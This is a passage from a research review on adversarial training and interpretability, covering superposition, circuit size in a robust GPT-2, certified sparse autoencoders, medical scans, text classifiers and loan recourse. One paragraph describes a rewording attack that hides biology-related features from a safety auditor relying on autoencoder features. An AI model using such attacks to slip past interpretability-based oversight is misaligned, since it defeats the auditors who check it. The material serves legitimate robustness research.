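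The two ResNet-18 studies can both be right. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the ImageNet network probably had less spare capacity. But one study measured reconstruction error and the other counted features, so testing whether the task made the difference would require using the same measure on both datasets.

These results also weaken the idea that robust networks seem more interpretable simply because they contain fewer features, since adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number. Having fewer features doesn't guarantee cleaner neurons either. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, cut effective features by up to half, and Bereska and colleagues suggest this is because it makes the network store each feature redundantly across several neurons.

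### Which features disappear?

Where adversarial training does reduce superposition, it may be removing the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using toy networks with 20 neurons and 100 features, of which 30 were strong (values multiplied by 6) and 70 were weak (values multiplied by 0.2). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity tested, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

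The match is exact partly because the experiment's setup favored it. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, which is roughly 0.9 or more with these settings. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could erase or fake one completely with a fraction of the budget. The network also lost little by dropping the weak features, because they contributed little to the reconstruction error. Non-robust features in photographs are harder to give up because they help predict the label. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, that robust training discards features and so leaves fewer to share the neurons, but it doesn't show how much of the change in a real classifier comes from it.

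### Simpler features and smaller circuits

Fewer or cleaner features would help little if the network still combined them in a complicated way. In a second paper, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) measured features and circuits in the same pair of language models. Both started from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and were trained further on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order. One was trained normally, while the other was also trained on attacks that shifted each token's embedding by up to 10% of the average embedding's length. Such an attack raised the normally trained model's prediction error by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

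The main task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", where the right answer is "Anna". Both models chose the right name more than 99% of the time, so a difference in skill alone could not explain a difference between their circuits.

The robust model was simpler than the ordinary model by two measures of its features. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.7% less error, and 1,196 autoencoder features were active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary model.

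To find circuits, Elimadi treated each model as a graph of 156 parts joined by 32,491 edges and ranked the edges by their estimated effect on the answer. He kept the k highest-ranked edges and gave every other edge the value it would have if the names in the sentence were swapped. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{original})-Y(\text{swapped})}$$

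where Y is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. If the complete model has a Y of 4 on the original sentence and −4 on the swapped one, a circuit with a Y of 3.2 has a faithfulness of 0.9.

| Edges kept | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
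| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The robust model has a smaller circuit than the ordinary model only when the circuit must be highly faithful. At 70% faithfulness, the ordinary model needs 512 edges and the robust one needs 1,000. At 85%, both need 1,000. At 90%, the ordinary model needs 4,000 and the robust one 1,000, and at 95%, the ordinary model needs 16,000 and the robust one 2,000. All six adversarially trained versions of the model need fewer edges than the ordinary one at 90% and 95%, as does a robust model trained on a different collection of text.

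The robust model's eightfold advantage at 95% faithfulness depends on counting the first time it reaches that level. It passes 95% at 2,000 edges but drops to 92% at 4,000. If a circuit must stay above 95% as edges are added, the robust model needs 8,000 edges and the ordinary one 16,000, a twofold difference. The fourfold advantage at 90% does not have this problem, but the two curves are only four percentage points apart at 1,000 edges. The ordinary model's curve is so flat beyond that point that a small difference in faithfulness corresponds to a large difference in edges.

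The search method may also favour the robust model. It estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and these estimates should be more accurate in a network that responds smoothly to change. Part of the difference in circuit size might therefore arise because the method finds small circuits more easily in the robust model. Elimadi acknowledges that the comparison uses the smallest circuit found by a fixed procedure, which may not be the smallest that exists.

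Whether the robust model is simpler therefore depends on how complete an account of its name choices is needed. For a rough account, the ordinary model has a slightly smaller circuit, even though it has more active features. The robust model's circuit is smaller when the account must be nearly complete, but it still has at least a thousand edges, each of which needs an explanation.

### When an interpretation can be certified

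An interpretable replacement network is a readable network that stands in for part of a model. One kind is the sparse autoencoder. Another is the transcoder, which uses sparse features to compute the same output as a block of neurons from the same input. Researchers usually check that a replacement matches the model on ordinary inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026) show in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that this check is not enough, because small changes in wording can change which features activate in the replacement.

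They compared the 20 most active features before and after a change in wording. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the overlap, averaged over layers, when they replaced one word with a synonym and when another language model rephrased the whole sentence.

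| Model | Autoencoder: one synonym | Autoencoder: rephrased | Transcoder: one synonym | Transcoder: rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

In one example sentence about how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment, four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" concern biology. After an attack based on replacing "someone" with "somebody", none of the four remain in the top eight, so a safety auditor who relied on them might miss the topic. However, the attack is stronger than a change of wording because it searched through mixtures of the activations that different wordings produce, and there may be no real sentence that produces the mixture it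 found.

Unlike the attacks on saliency maps, replacing a word with a synonym can also change the model's own prediction. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of these single-word changes, and a faithful replacement should reflect those differences. Ladner and Althoff therefore ask separately whether the replacement matches the model and whether its top features stay the same.

For the match, they define a replacement R as δ-equivalent to the model's own calculation M over a set H of activations if

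$$\|M(h)-R(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every }h\text{ in }H$$

No output of the replacement may then differ from the model's by more than δ anywhere in H. For an autoencoder, M(h) is h, since the autoencoder's task is to reproduce the activations. The proof method requires H to be a box, in which each activation can vary independently within a fixed range. It calculates a region that contains every difference between the outputs of M and R, and certifies the replacement if that region lies within δ of zero. Ladner and Althoff proved that the certificate is always correct. However, the method can fail to certify a replacement that meets the bound, because the calculated region may be larger than the true one.

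Certifying the top features requires another condition. A feature is certain to stay among the top K if fewer than K other features can reach its lowest possible value within the box. Suppose K is 2, and feature A can range from 5 to 7, B from 3 to 6, and C from 2 to 4. Only B can reach A's minimum of 5, so A always stays in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's minimum of 3, so B has no such guarantee. This condition is useful only if the replacement also closely matches the model, because a replacement that always reported the same features would satisfy it.

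In GPT-2, the certified gap between replacement and model was substantial in every layer and larger in later ones. Attacks designed to find large differences showed the same trend, so loose calculations did not cause it. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 to keep the region of possible differences small. This cut the certified gap by about 90% and left an average of only 14 features active. Yet only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a change in wording.

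They attribute this result to GPT-2 itself, which is very sensitive to changes in wording. If they are right, a stable interpretation requires a robust model as well as a faithful replacement, and adversarial training should increase the number of features that can be certified. They did not test a robust language model. The low number may also be partly due to the conservative calculation, since more features may be stable than the method can prove.

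The certificates apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from the activations that reworded sentences produced there. They did not prove that everything leaving one layer stays inside the next layer's box. In GPT-2's layer 6, the box would have to be about five times larger for such a proof. A certificate also does not establish whether a feature's human-readable label is correct, or whether the replacement lacks a feature that would have revealed unsafe behaviour.

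### From small networks to large language models

Large language models almost certainly use superposition. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 numbers, so the directions for different tokens have to overlap. The toy experiments give good reason to expect that attackers can exploit such overlaps, but not that the overlaps are a large model's main weakness.

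The effect of adversarial training on a large model's features is harder to predict. According to Bereska and colleagues, the effect depends on the network's capacity relative to the demands of its task. A large language model has far more capacity than a digit classifier, but its task is also far more demanding. They have not tested their measure of superposition on adversarially trained language models or on any model with billions of parameters.

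The evidence on circuits comes from one small model and one task on which both versions performed equally well. On another task, predicting a year later than the one in the sentence, robust training lowered the model's score from 0.67 to 0.44. Its circuit was again smaller at 95% faithfulness, but that may be because the model had lost part of the skill. The training protected the model against shifts in its embeddings, but Elimadi did not test whether it resisted changes in wording like those Ladner and Althoff used.

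The fragility of replacement networks has the broadest support, since it appeared in all five model families, with up to about two billion parameters. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but a controlled comparison at that size would also need an adversarially trained copy of the model that has kept its abilities. Even with GPT-2 Small, Elimadi had to start from the pretrained model, because a version trained from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens chose the right name only 55% of the time.

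## Do findings from photographs hold for medical scans and text?

A medical scan is a grid of pixels, so attacks and saliency maps work on it as they do on a photograph. But the sign of a disease may be as faint as an attacker's changes, and labelled scans are much scarcer than labelled photographs. Text differs more, because an attacker can't change a word by a small percentage, as they can a pixel, and a gradient over words does not form a picture.

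### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked scans

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 lung CT patches. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with dual batch normalisation on each kind of scan. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the common 8/255.

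Batch normalisation keeps a network's internal values on a steady scale. For each feature, a normalisation layer subtracts the average over the current batch of training images, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Attacked images can have different averages from clean ones. For example, if a feature averages 2 on clean scans and 4 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, an equal mixture has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. A typical clean scan is then normalised to −0.7 and a typical attacked one to 0.7, and later layers have to process both values. If each group has its own normalisation layers, both are normalised to 0.

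The dual method gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, with parameters γ for clean scans and γ′ for attacked ones. All other parameters θ′ are shared. Training minimises the average of

$$L(x,y;\,\theta',\gamma)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y;\,\theta',\gamma')$$

AdvProp, which raised accuracy on ImageNet, uses the same device.

On the knee and lung scans, adversarial training with a single set of normalisation layers significantly lowered AUC. AUC fell less on the much larger set of chest X-rays. With two sets of layers, Han and colleagues found no significant difference from ordinary training on any of the three datasets. On 22,433 chest X-rays from another institution, the chest network with two sets came close to the ordinarily trained one, but was slightly worse at recognising enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue.

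The external test is the stronger evidence because the main test set for chest X-rays had only 202 images, and the study counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001. A moderate loss in accuracy on the main set could easily have gone unnoticed.

Other groups had found that adversarial training makes networks less accurate. Han and colleagues think this is most likely because those groups used a single set of normalisation layers. In their account, adversarial training with a single set makes the network insensitive to all small changes, including those that distinguish one disease from another. They also found that after such training the first 35 layers, about 65% of the network, carried nearly the same information, as though the network had become shallower. In the dual network, this happened only when it used the normalisation layers for attacked scans.

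The amount of data also mattered. For enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and air around the lungs, the network with one set did about as well with 10% of the X-rays as with all of them, while the dual network kept improving with more data. For pneumonia, which appears in only 2.4% of the X-rays, both kinds of adversarial training were less accurate and less stable than ordinary training.

The dual network is in effect two classifiers that share most of their parameters. One set of normalisation layers makes it accurate on clean scans, and the other makes it resistant to attack. A hospital would have to choose which set to use for each scan without knowing whether anyone had altered the scan. The study therefore shows that adversarial training does not have to reduce a network's accuracy on clean scans, but it does not show that a single classifier can be as accurate on them as an ordinary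 one and also resist attacks.

### What the radiologists saw

Six radiologists rated from 0 to 5 how well plain-gradient maps guided them to the disease, using 100 images of each kind. A 0 meant the map had no relation to the disease, and a 5 meant it pointed to the disease clearly and unambiguously. The table gives the average ratings.

| Scans | Ordinary training | Adversarial, one set | Adversarial, two sets |
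|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Adversarial training made the maps more useful to specialists, which matches the findings on photographs, although on knee scans most of the gain came only with the second set of layers. The maps were still far from good, since even the best average ratings fell between 2 (a doubtful relation) and 3 (a definite but partial one).

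Han and colleagues also tested whether training with random noise would work as well as adversarial training. One radiologist gave X-ray maps average ratings of 1.14 and 1.35 when the networks were trained with weak and strong pixel noise, and 2.14 when the network was adversarially trained. Training on the worst change to each image therefore produced better maps than training on random changes.

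Like those by computer-vision students, these ratings measure how plausible a map looks, not how faithful it is. The article's main text also does not specify which normalisation layers produced the maps. This matters because maps made with the layers for clean scans would explain the accurate classifier, which may not be the robust one.

Robustness learned from photographs can carry over to X-rays. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last layer of five robust ImageNet networks and one ordinary one to recognise broken bones. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, the robust networks kept between 69% and 87% accuracy, while the ordinary one fell to 0%. The robust networks were also more accurate on unaltered X-rays, at 97.6% to 99.2% against 93.5%. They also report that the robust networks' explanation maps agreed better with the fracture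 regions a specialist had marked. But the networks differed in architecture as well as robustness, and retraining all the layers might have helped the ordinary network catch up.

Even a map that marks the right place may not improve a doctor's decisions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The review treats the final 0.8-point difference as no added accuracy from the map. Of the decisions surgeons changed because of the explanations, 31% were changed wrongly. Clinicians in other studies said they understood and trusted such maps, but favourable ratings don't show that the maps improve decisions. Another review, *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, found that people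 checked the explanations in only 10 (8%) of its studies. Han and colleagues leave open whether the clearer maps of robust networks would improve diagnosis.

### Smaller networks for simpler images

On photographs, larger networks usually resist attacks better. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) found that larger networks resisted attacks worse when they were ordinarily trained on chest X-rays, close-up photographs of skin, or retinal scans. The study compared a simple five-layer network with ResNets of 8 to 50 layers, all about 95% to 97% accurate on unaltered images. The table gives accuracy under PGD attack. Accuracies are best compared within a row, because the attack budgets were larger for the adversarially trained networks.

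| Images | Training | Five layers (%) | ResNet-8 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | ordinary | 88.4 | 15.1 | 0.8 |
| | adversarial | not tested | 82.1 | 61.1 |
| Skin | ordinary | 92.6 | 53.3 | 43.6 |
| | adversarial | not tested | 82.4 | 74.9 |
| Retina | ordinary | 78.4 | 55.9 | 36.1 |
| | adversarial | not tested | 47.3 | 68.0 |

For ordinary training, the table uses the budget at which the networks differed most, which exaggerates the typical gap. The five-layer network also has a different design from the ResNets, so its lead may not be due to size alone. Comparing ResNet-8 with ResNet-50 is fairer, and the smaller network still did better on all three kinds of image. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a large network draws an unnecessarily complicated boundary for a simple medical task and leaves many images close to that boundary.

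In the example saliency maps from Rodriguez and colleagues, the five-layer network concentrated on the regions that matter for diagnosis, while the ordinary ResNet-50 also responded to irrelevant areas. This fits the idea that more robust networks have more readable maps. After adversarial training, however, ResNet-50 had more concentrated maps than ResNet-8 on all three kinds of image, even though ResNet-8 was more robust on chest X-rays and skin images. The comparison rests on a few pictures, and they did not score the maps.

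They advise hospitals that cannot carry out adversarial training to use the smallest adequate network. On retinal scans, ResNet-50 was both the most robust and the most accurate network after adversarial training, so the advice would no longer hold for a hospital that became able to do it.

### Do explanations of scans stay the same?

An attacker could mislead a doctor who is choosing where to take a biopsy by moving the highlighted area without changing the diagnosis. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested this kind of attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, using skin, retina and chest images, eight networks and ten attribution methods. Their attack changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 (an ℓ∞ limit) and lowered the attribution scores of the pixels that had mattered most, while keeping the predicted class.

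The result depended heavily on the similarity measure. For ResNet-50 on skin images, structural similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.29 for the plain gradient and 0.62 for SmoothGrad, where 1 means identical. A second measure first blurs both maps slightly, so that a shift of importance to a neighbouring pixel counts for little. The two methods scored 0.75 and 0.78 on this measure. The attack had scrambled the fine detail of the plain-gradient map but left most of its importance in the same area, and a doctor may only need to know the area.

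Harmless changes to the images also altered the maps. Lowering the contrast of skin images hardly affected accuracy, but the structural similarity of Grad-CAM++ maps fell to 0.58 on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, while it stayed at 0.95 on ResNet-50. The stability of the maps thus depends on the architecture for scans, as it does for photographs.

SmoothGrad's score on ResNet-50 was almost the same under attack (0.62), reduced contrast (0.62), JPEG compression (0.61) and speckle noise (0.61). The random noise that SmoothGrad adds probably explains much of the difference between its maps of the original and altered images. If so, the scores overstate how sensitive its maps are to changes in the image, but a doctor who ran it twice on the same scan could get two different maps.

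None of the eight networks was adversarially trained, so the study does not show whether robust training would steady the explanations of scans.

### What is a small change to a sentence?

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, by an embedding of several hundred numbers. A point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and "great" is not a word, so an attacker who wants a real sentence has to swap whole words. With N words and M possible replacements for each, there are

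$$(M+1)^N-1$$

altered versions. A sentence of 20 words with five synonyms each has about 3.7 million billion. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, point out that this rules out an exhaustive search, so attacks on text look for a good combination one word at a time. The perturbation budget becomes a set of rules, for example that a replacement must be the same part of speech and that the whole sentence must keep its meaning. Other attacks add a sentence that does not affect the right answer.

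Explanations also differ for text. The gradient for one word is a list of several hundred numbers, which an attribution method has to reduce to a single score. The most striking finding about robust image networks is that their raw gradients can show the outline of an object, such as a dog. This has no direct counterpart in text, because the raw gradient for a word doesn't form a recognizable picture.

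Even the linear case works differently. Imagine a classifier that adds up a weight w for each word in a review and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. If an attacker may replace any word with a synonym, the lowest total for a positive review is

$$\sum_i \min_{v\,\in\,S(x_i)} w_v$$

where S(xᵢ) contains the i-th word and its permitted synonyms. If "great" has a weight of 2 and "superb" a weight of 0.5, swapping one for the other costs 1.5. Training can remove this loss by giving both words a weight of 1.25, and has no reason to push either towards zero. An ℓ∞ attack on an image penalises every unit of weight, whereas a synonym attack penalises only differences between synonyms. Adversarial training on text should therefore make explanations more consistent between synonyms, but not necessarily sparser.

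### Adversarial training of text classifiers

Yoo and Qi trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, reviews from Yelp, and pairs of sentences. Their attack, A2T, uses the size of each word's gradient to decide which words to replace first, and replaces them with close synonyms from a list. A variant, A2T-MLM, uses a language model to generate the replacements instead, which produces fluent text but may change the meaning. In each round of training, Yoo and Qi attacked 20% of the examples and added the successful attacks to the training data.

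After BERT was trained with A2T, the same attack fooled it on 12.7% of IMDB reviews, down from 42.9%. The model remained vulnerable to TextFooler, an attack not used in training, which succeeded on 66.0% of reviews, down from 85.0%. Accuracy on unaltered text rose slightly in six of eight cases, so the loss of accuracy seen with photographs mostly did not appear.

To test explanations, Yoo and Qi had LIME rank the words in 1,000 texts per dataset, removed the highest-ranked words one by one, and recorded the drop in the model's confidence. Their score is

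$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\text{average drop after removing the top }k\text{ words}\big)$$

with K = 10. If K were 2 and the average confidence fell from 90% to 60% and then to 30%, the drops would be 30 and 60 points and the score 30. A higher score suggests that LIME found words the model really used.

| Model | Data | Ordinary | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IMDB | 7.78 | 10.74 | 9.12 |
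| | Rotten Tomatoes | 33.43 | 34.25 | 32.17 |
| | Yelp | 12.78 | 13.18 | 11.14 |
| RoBERTa | IMDB | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| | Rotten Tomatoes | 0.01 | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| | Yelp | −1.09 | −1.01 | −1.13 |

A2T raised the score in all six cases, but only the gain for BERT on IMDB was substantial. For RoBERTa, removing LIME's top ten words hardly changed the model's confidence under any kind of training. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa may be harder to interpret, and a change of 0.08 is weak evidence about whether adversarial training helped. With A2T-MLM, the score fell in five of the six cases. Whether the score rose or fell depended on how the attack chose its replacement words, even with the same model, data and explanation method.

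Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, examined whether a model's predictions for two versions of a text have similar explanations. In one example, a film review called the film "a treat". When an attack changed "treat" to "cure", an adversarially trained model still classified the review correctly, but the word most important to its prediction changed from "treat" to "is".

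They measured this consistency with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the words and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. They ran tests on four architectures and four datasets with two synonym attacks, using Integrated Gradients to score the words. The table shows how many times standard adversarial training raised or lowered consistency compared with ordinary training.

| Architectures | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered |
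|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and convolutional network | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| BERT and DeBERTa | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The two older architectures, including the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time, behaved largely as expected from the linear example. The two transformers mostly did not. For example, BERT's consistency on news articles under TextFooler fell from 0.39 to 0.25. In a transformer, a word's effect depends on all the words around it, so training on a few swaps does not necessarily make two synonyms interchangeable in every context.

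These figures include pairs of texts for which the model's prediction changed, and the explanation should then change too, so they do not measure explanation stability alone. The attacks were also designed separately for each model, so the models were not compared on the same altered texts.

Chen and Ji's own method, FLAT, builds the equality between synonyms into training. It learns an importance score φ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary, uses the scores to decide how much of each word reaches the classifier, and minimises

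$$L_{\text{pred}}+\gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\ne x'_i}\big|\phi_{x_i}-\phi_{x'_i}\big|$$

FLAT's training loss has two parts. The first combines the prediction loss on original and attacked texts with a term that encourages the model to rely on a few important words. The second penalises any difference in importance between a word and its replacement. FLAT gave more consistent explanations than standard adversarial training in all 32 comparisons, and higher accuracy under attack in all 32 as well. Some of the consistency is built in, since the model receives a word and its synonym at similar strength. The accuracy gain isn't built in, and it contrasts with the CIFAR-10 experiments, where most explanation-aware forms of adversarial training did worse than the standard ones.

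### Models that must select their evidence first

The first stage of a rationale model selects words or sentences from the whole text, called the rationale, and the second makes the prediction using only the rationale. The explanation is therefore faithful in one respect, because words left out of the rationale cannot reach the second stage. But it does not show why the first stage chose that rationale, much as a concept bottleneck model does not show how it scores its concepts.

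Such a model might resist added text by not selecting it. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by inserting a misleading sentence that left the right answer unchanged, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. They compared BERT reading the whole text with two BERT-based rationale models, VIB and SPECTRA. The table gives F1 scores for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets, before and after the attack.

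| Task | Whole text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Question answering (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen, He and colleagues judge the rationale models more robust on four of the five tasks because their scores dropped less under attack. Part of that advantage comes from their lower scores before the attack. On SQuAD, the model that read the whole text still had the best score after the attack, and on MultiRC the three models scored almost the same. The rationale models were clearly better on beer reviews, and VIB was better on fact checking.

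On the hotel reviews, where the task was to judge cleanliness, the defence failed because its first stage had learned to look for words about cleanliness without checking what they described. When the added sentence described a car as "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected that adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new". The effect also depended on where the misleading sentence appeared. On SQuAD, placing it first lowered VIB's score from 77.1 to 40.9, while placing it last lowered the score only to 72.1.

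Training VIB on rationales that people had marked made its selections agree better with human ones, but it also made the attacks more damaging. On fact checking, this version included the misleading sentence in about 89% of its rationales, compared with 56% for plain VIB. VIB became more robust when the team instead inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the model for selecting them. Its accuracy on attacked FEVER texts rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, close to its score without an attack.

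These attacks did not adapt to the model, and Chen, He and colleagues expect stronger, gradient-based attacks would probably break all the models. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to attack the rationale instead of the prediction. The attack inserted five short strings of words into each text, chosen so that five kinds of rationale model would keep their answers but select different evidence. The models often selected punctuation, meaningless words or the inserted strings. Neither a stronger encoder nor training on human rationales prevented this.

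Zhang, Kong and colleagues then trained one of these models on attacked texts to make its predictions more robust. Its rationales did not become significantly harder to change, and one version on film reviews became easier to change. But on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training had almost eliminated attacks on Grad-CAM maps. The training may explain this difference as much as the kind of data does. The text model was trained on a ready-made collection of attacked examples, while the image networks were trained on new worst-case changes generated throughout training. The inserted strings were also unlike the word changes in that collection.

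### The gap in research on current language models

Very little research from 2025 or 2026 tests whether adversarial training changes how well a large language model's answers can be explained. The experiment on GPT-2 Small's circuits comes closest, but it examines the model's internal workings, and GPT-2 Small is far smaller than the models in use. Current models write text rather than classify it as BERT and RoBERTa do, and people usually get an explanation by asking the model for one.

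Recent work tends to train such self-explanations directly. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates which words influenced a model's prediction, uses them to build example explanations, and trains language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to produce similar ones. Some explanations list the important words, some remove them from the text, and some edit the text so that the prediction would change. The training involves no adversarial attacks, so the study cannot show how robustness and explanation affect each other. Testing that would require two copies of a model, only one of them adversarially trained, and the same checks on both of whether their stated reasons match what changes their answers.

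### Where the likeness ends

The theory of sparse maps depends on every pixel being able to move a little in either direction, which is true of scans as well as photographs. Han and colleagues therefore use the ℓ1 norm of the gradient to explain the sparse maps they saw. However, the features that survive training may match those that people use less well in scans than in photographs. Someone can recognise a dog after every pixel has moved by 8/255, but a radiologist may depend on fine texture that a change of this size could hide or imitate. The high ratings came from networks trained with a much smaller budget, so they do not show that a larger one would suit scans equally well.

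In text, the researcher decides what the model should ignore by choosing which word replacements to permit. A careful list of synonyms can supply the human priors that Ilyas and colleagues called for, which would explain why A2T improved LIME's scores while A2T-MLM, which permits looser replacements, mostly lowered them. For some attacks and architectures, the text results support Cresswell's warning about data other than images, but in other cases explanations improved without any loss of accuracy.

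## What happens with loan applications and network security data?

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that an income about 7,000 higher would have been enough. A change that would reverse the decision is called recourse, and the applicant wants it to be small. Robust training tends to make it larger, because a robust model still refuses the loan after small changes to the application.

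### The ε bound on recourse

If no change with an ℓ∞ norm below ε can turn an applicant's refusal into an approval, any counterfactual for that applicant must change at least one feature by ε or more. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any kind of model.

A linear model shows the size of the effect. Let income and savings each run from 0 to 1, with one unit worth 100,000, and let the bank approve a loan when the score s is zero or more:

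$$s = 3\times\text{income}+1\times\text{savings}-2$$

An applicant with an income of 50,000 and savings of 30,000 scores 1.5 + 0.3 − 2 = −0.2. Raising both features by 0.05 adds 0.05 × (3 + 1) = 0.2, just enough for approval, so the nearest counterfactual in the ℓ∞ norm is 0.05 away. If only income changes, it must rise by 0.2/3, or about 6,700. For the refusal to withstand every change smaller than 0.1, the applicant's score would have to be −0.4 or lower. If the bank did this by changing the 2 in the formula to 2.2, the required rise in income would double to about 13,300.

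The bound applies only to refusals that are robust. Replacing 2 with 2.2 protects refusals but brings approved applicants closer to the boundary, so it does not make the whole model more robust. Adversarial training has to find weights that keep both approved and refused applicants away from the boundary. Where it fails to protect a refusal, that applicant may still be able to get approved by making a small change.

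### How much more did recourse cost?

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured the effect on three datasets: German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), Adult (48,842 people, used to predict whether they earn over $50,000) and COMPAS (18,876 defendants). They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks with budgets ε from 0 to 0.3, where 0 gives an ordinary model.

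Four methods then searched for recourse. One follows the gradient, another samples random points in a growing sphere around the applicant, and a third searches among inputs from a generator trained on real data. The fourth seeks recourse that will stay valid if the bank later changes its model. The study measured cost as the ℓ2 distance between the applicant and the suggested profile, and validity as the share of suggestions that the model would accept. Suggestions can fail because each search has limited computation.

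The cost of recourse was always higher for robust models than for ordinary ones, and the gap widened as the budget ε grew. Validity fell, averaging zero for budgets above 0.2. On the Adult dataset, at a budget of 0.3, making the neural network deeper or wider barely changed either result.

The paper's theorems are weaker evidence than its experiments. The cost theorems limit how much the two models' costs can differ in either direction, so they do not prove that robust models raise the cost of recourse. The validity theorem gives a condition under which the ordinary model should do at least as well, but the condition does not guarantee this. It always holds when both models lead to the same suggestion, and the robust model can still give that suggestion the higher score.

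Part of the extra cost may also come from the search. The gradient method looks for a new profile x′ that minimises

$$\big(f(x')-t\big)^2+\lambda\,d(x',x)$$

where f is the model's score, t a target score, d the distance from the original profile x, and λ the weight on distance. Suppose that training halves all three numbers in the bank's formula. Every decision stays the same, and so does the distance to the boundary. But if t is 1 and λ is tiny, the ℓ2 cost of reaching the target rises from 0.38 to 0.70, because each unit of income now adds less to the score. Adversarial training tends to shrink weights, so it can raise the measured cost in this way without moving the boundary. The gradient method did show the largest cost increases on most datasets, although Krishna and colleagues suggest that the other methods' larger samples may explain this. The two sampling methods look only for a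 changed decision, so a fixed target score cannot explain why their costs rose too.

### Were the robust models still useful?

Krishna and colleagues found that recourse had a validity of zero above a budget of 0.2. A model that refused everyone would give the same result, because no change to an application could overturn a refusal, so it matters how accurate those models still were. The paper plots accuracy under attack, which rose with the training budget, but does not report accuracy on unaltered data. Accuracy under attack is not enough to rule out a model that gives everyone the same answer. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so a model that always predicted the lower income would be right about three quarters of the time, with or without an attack.

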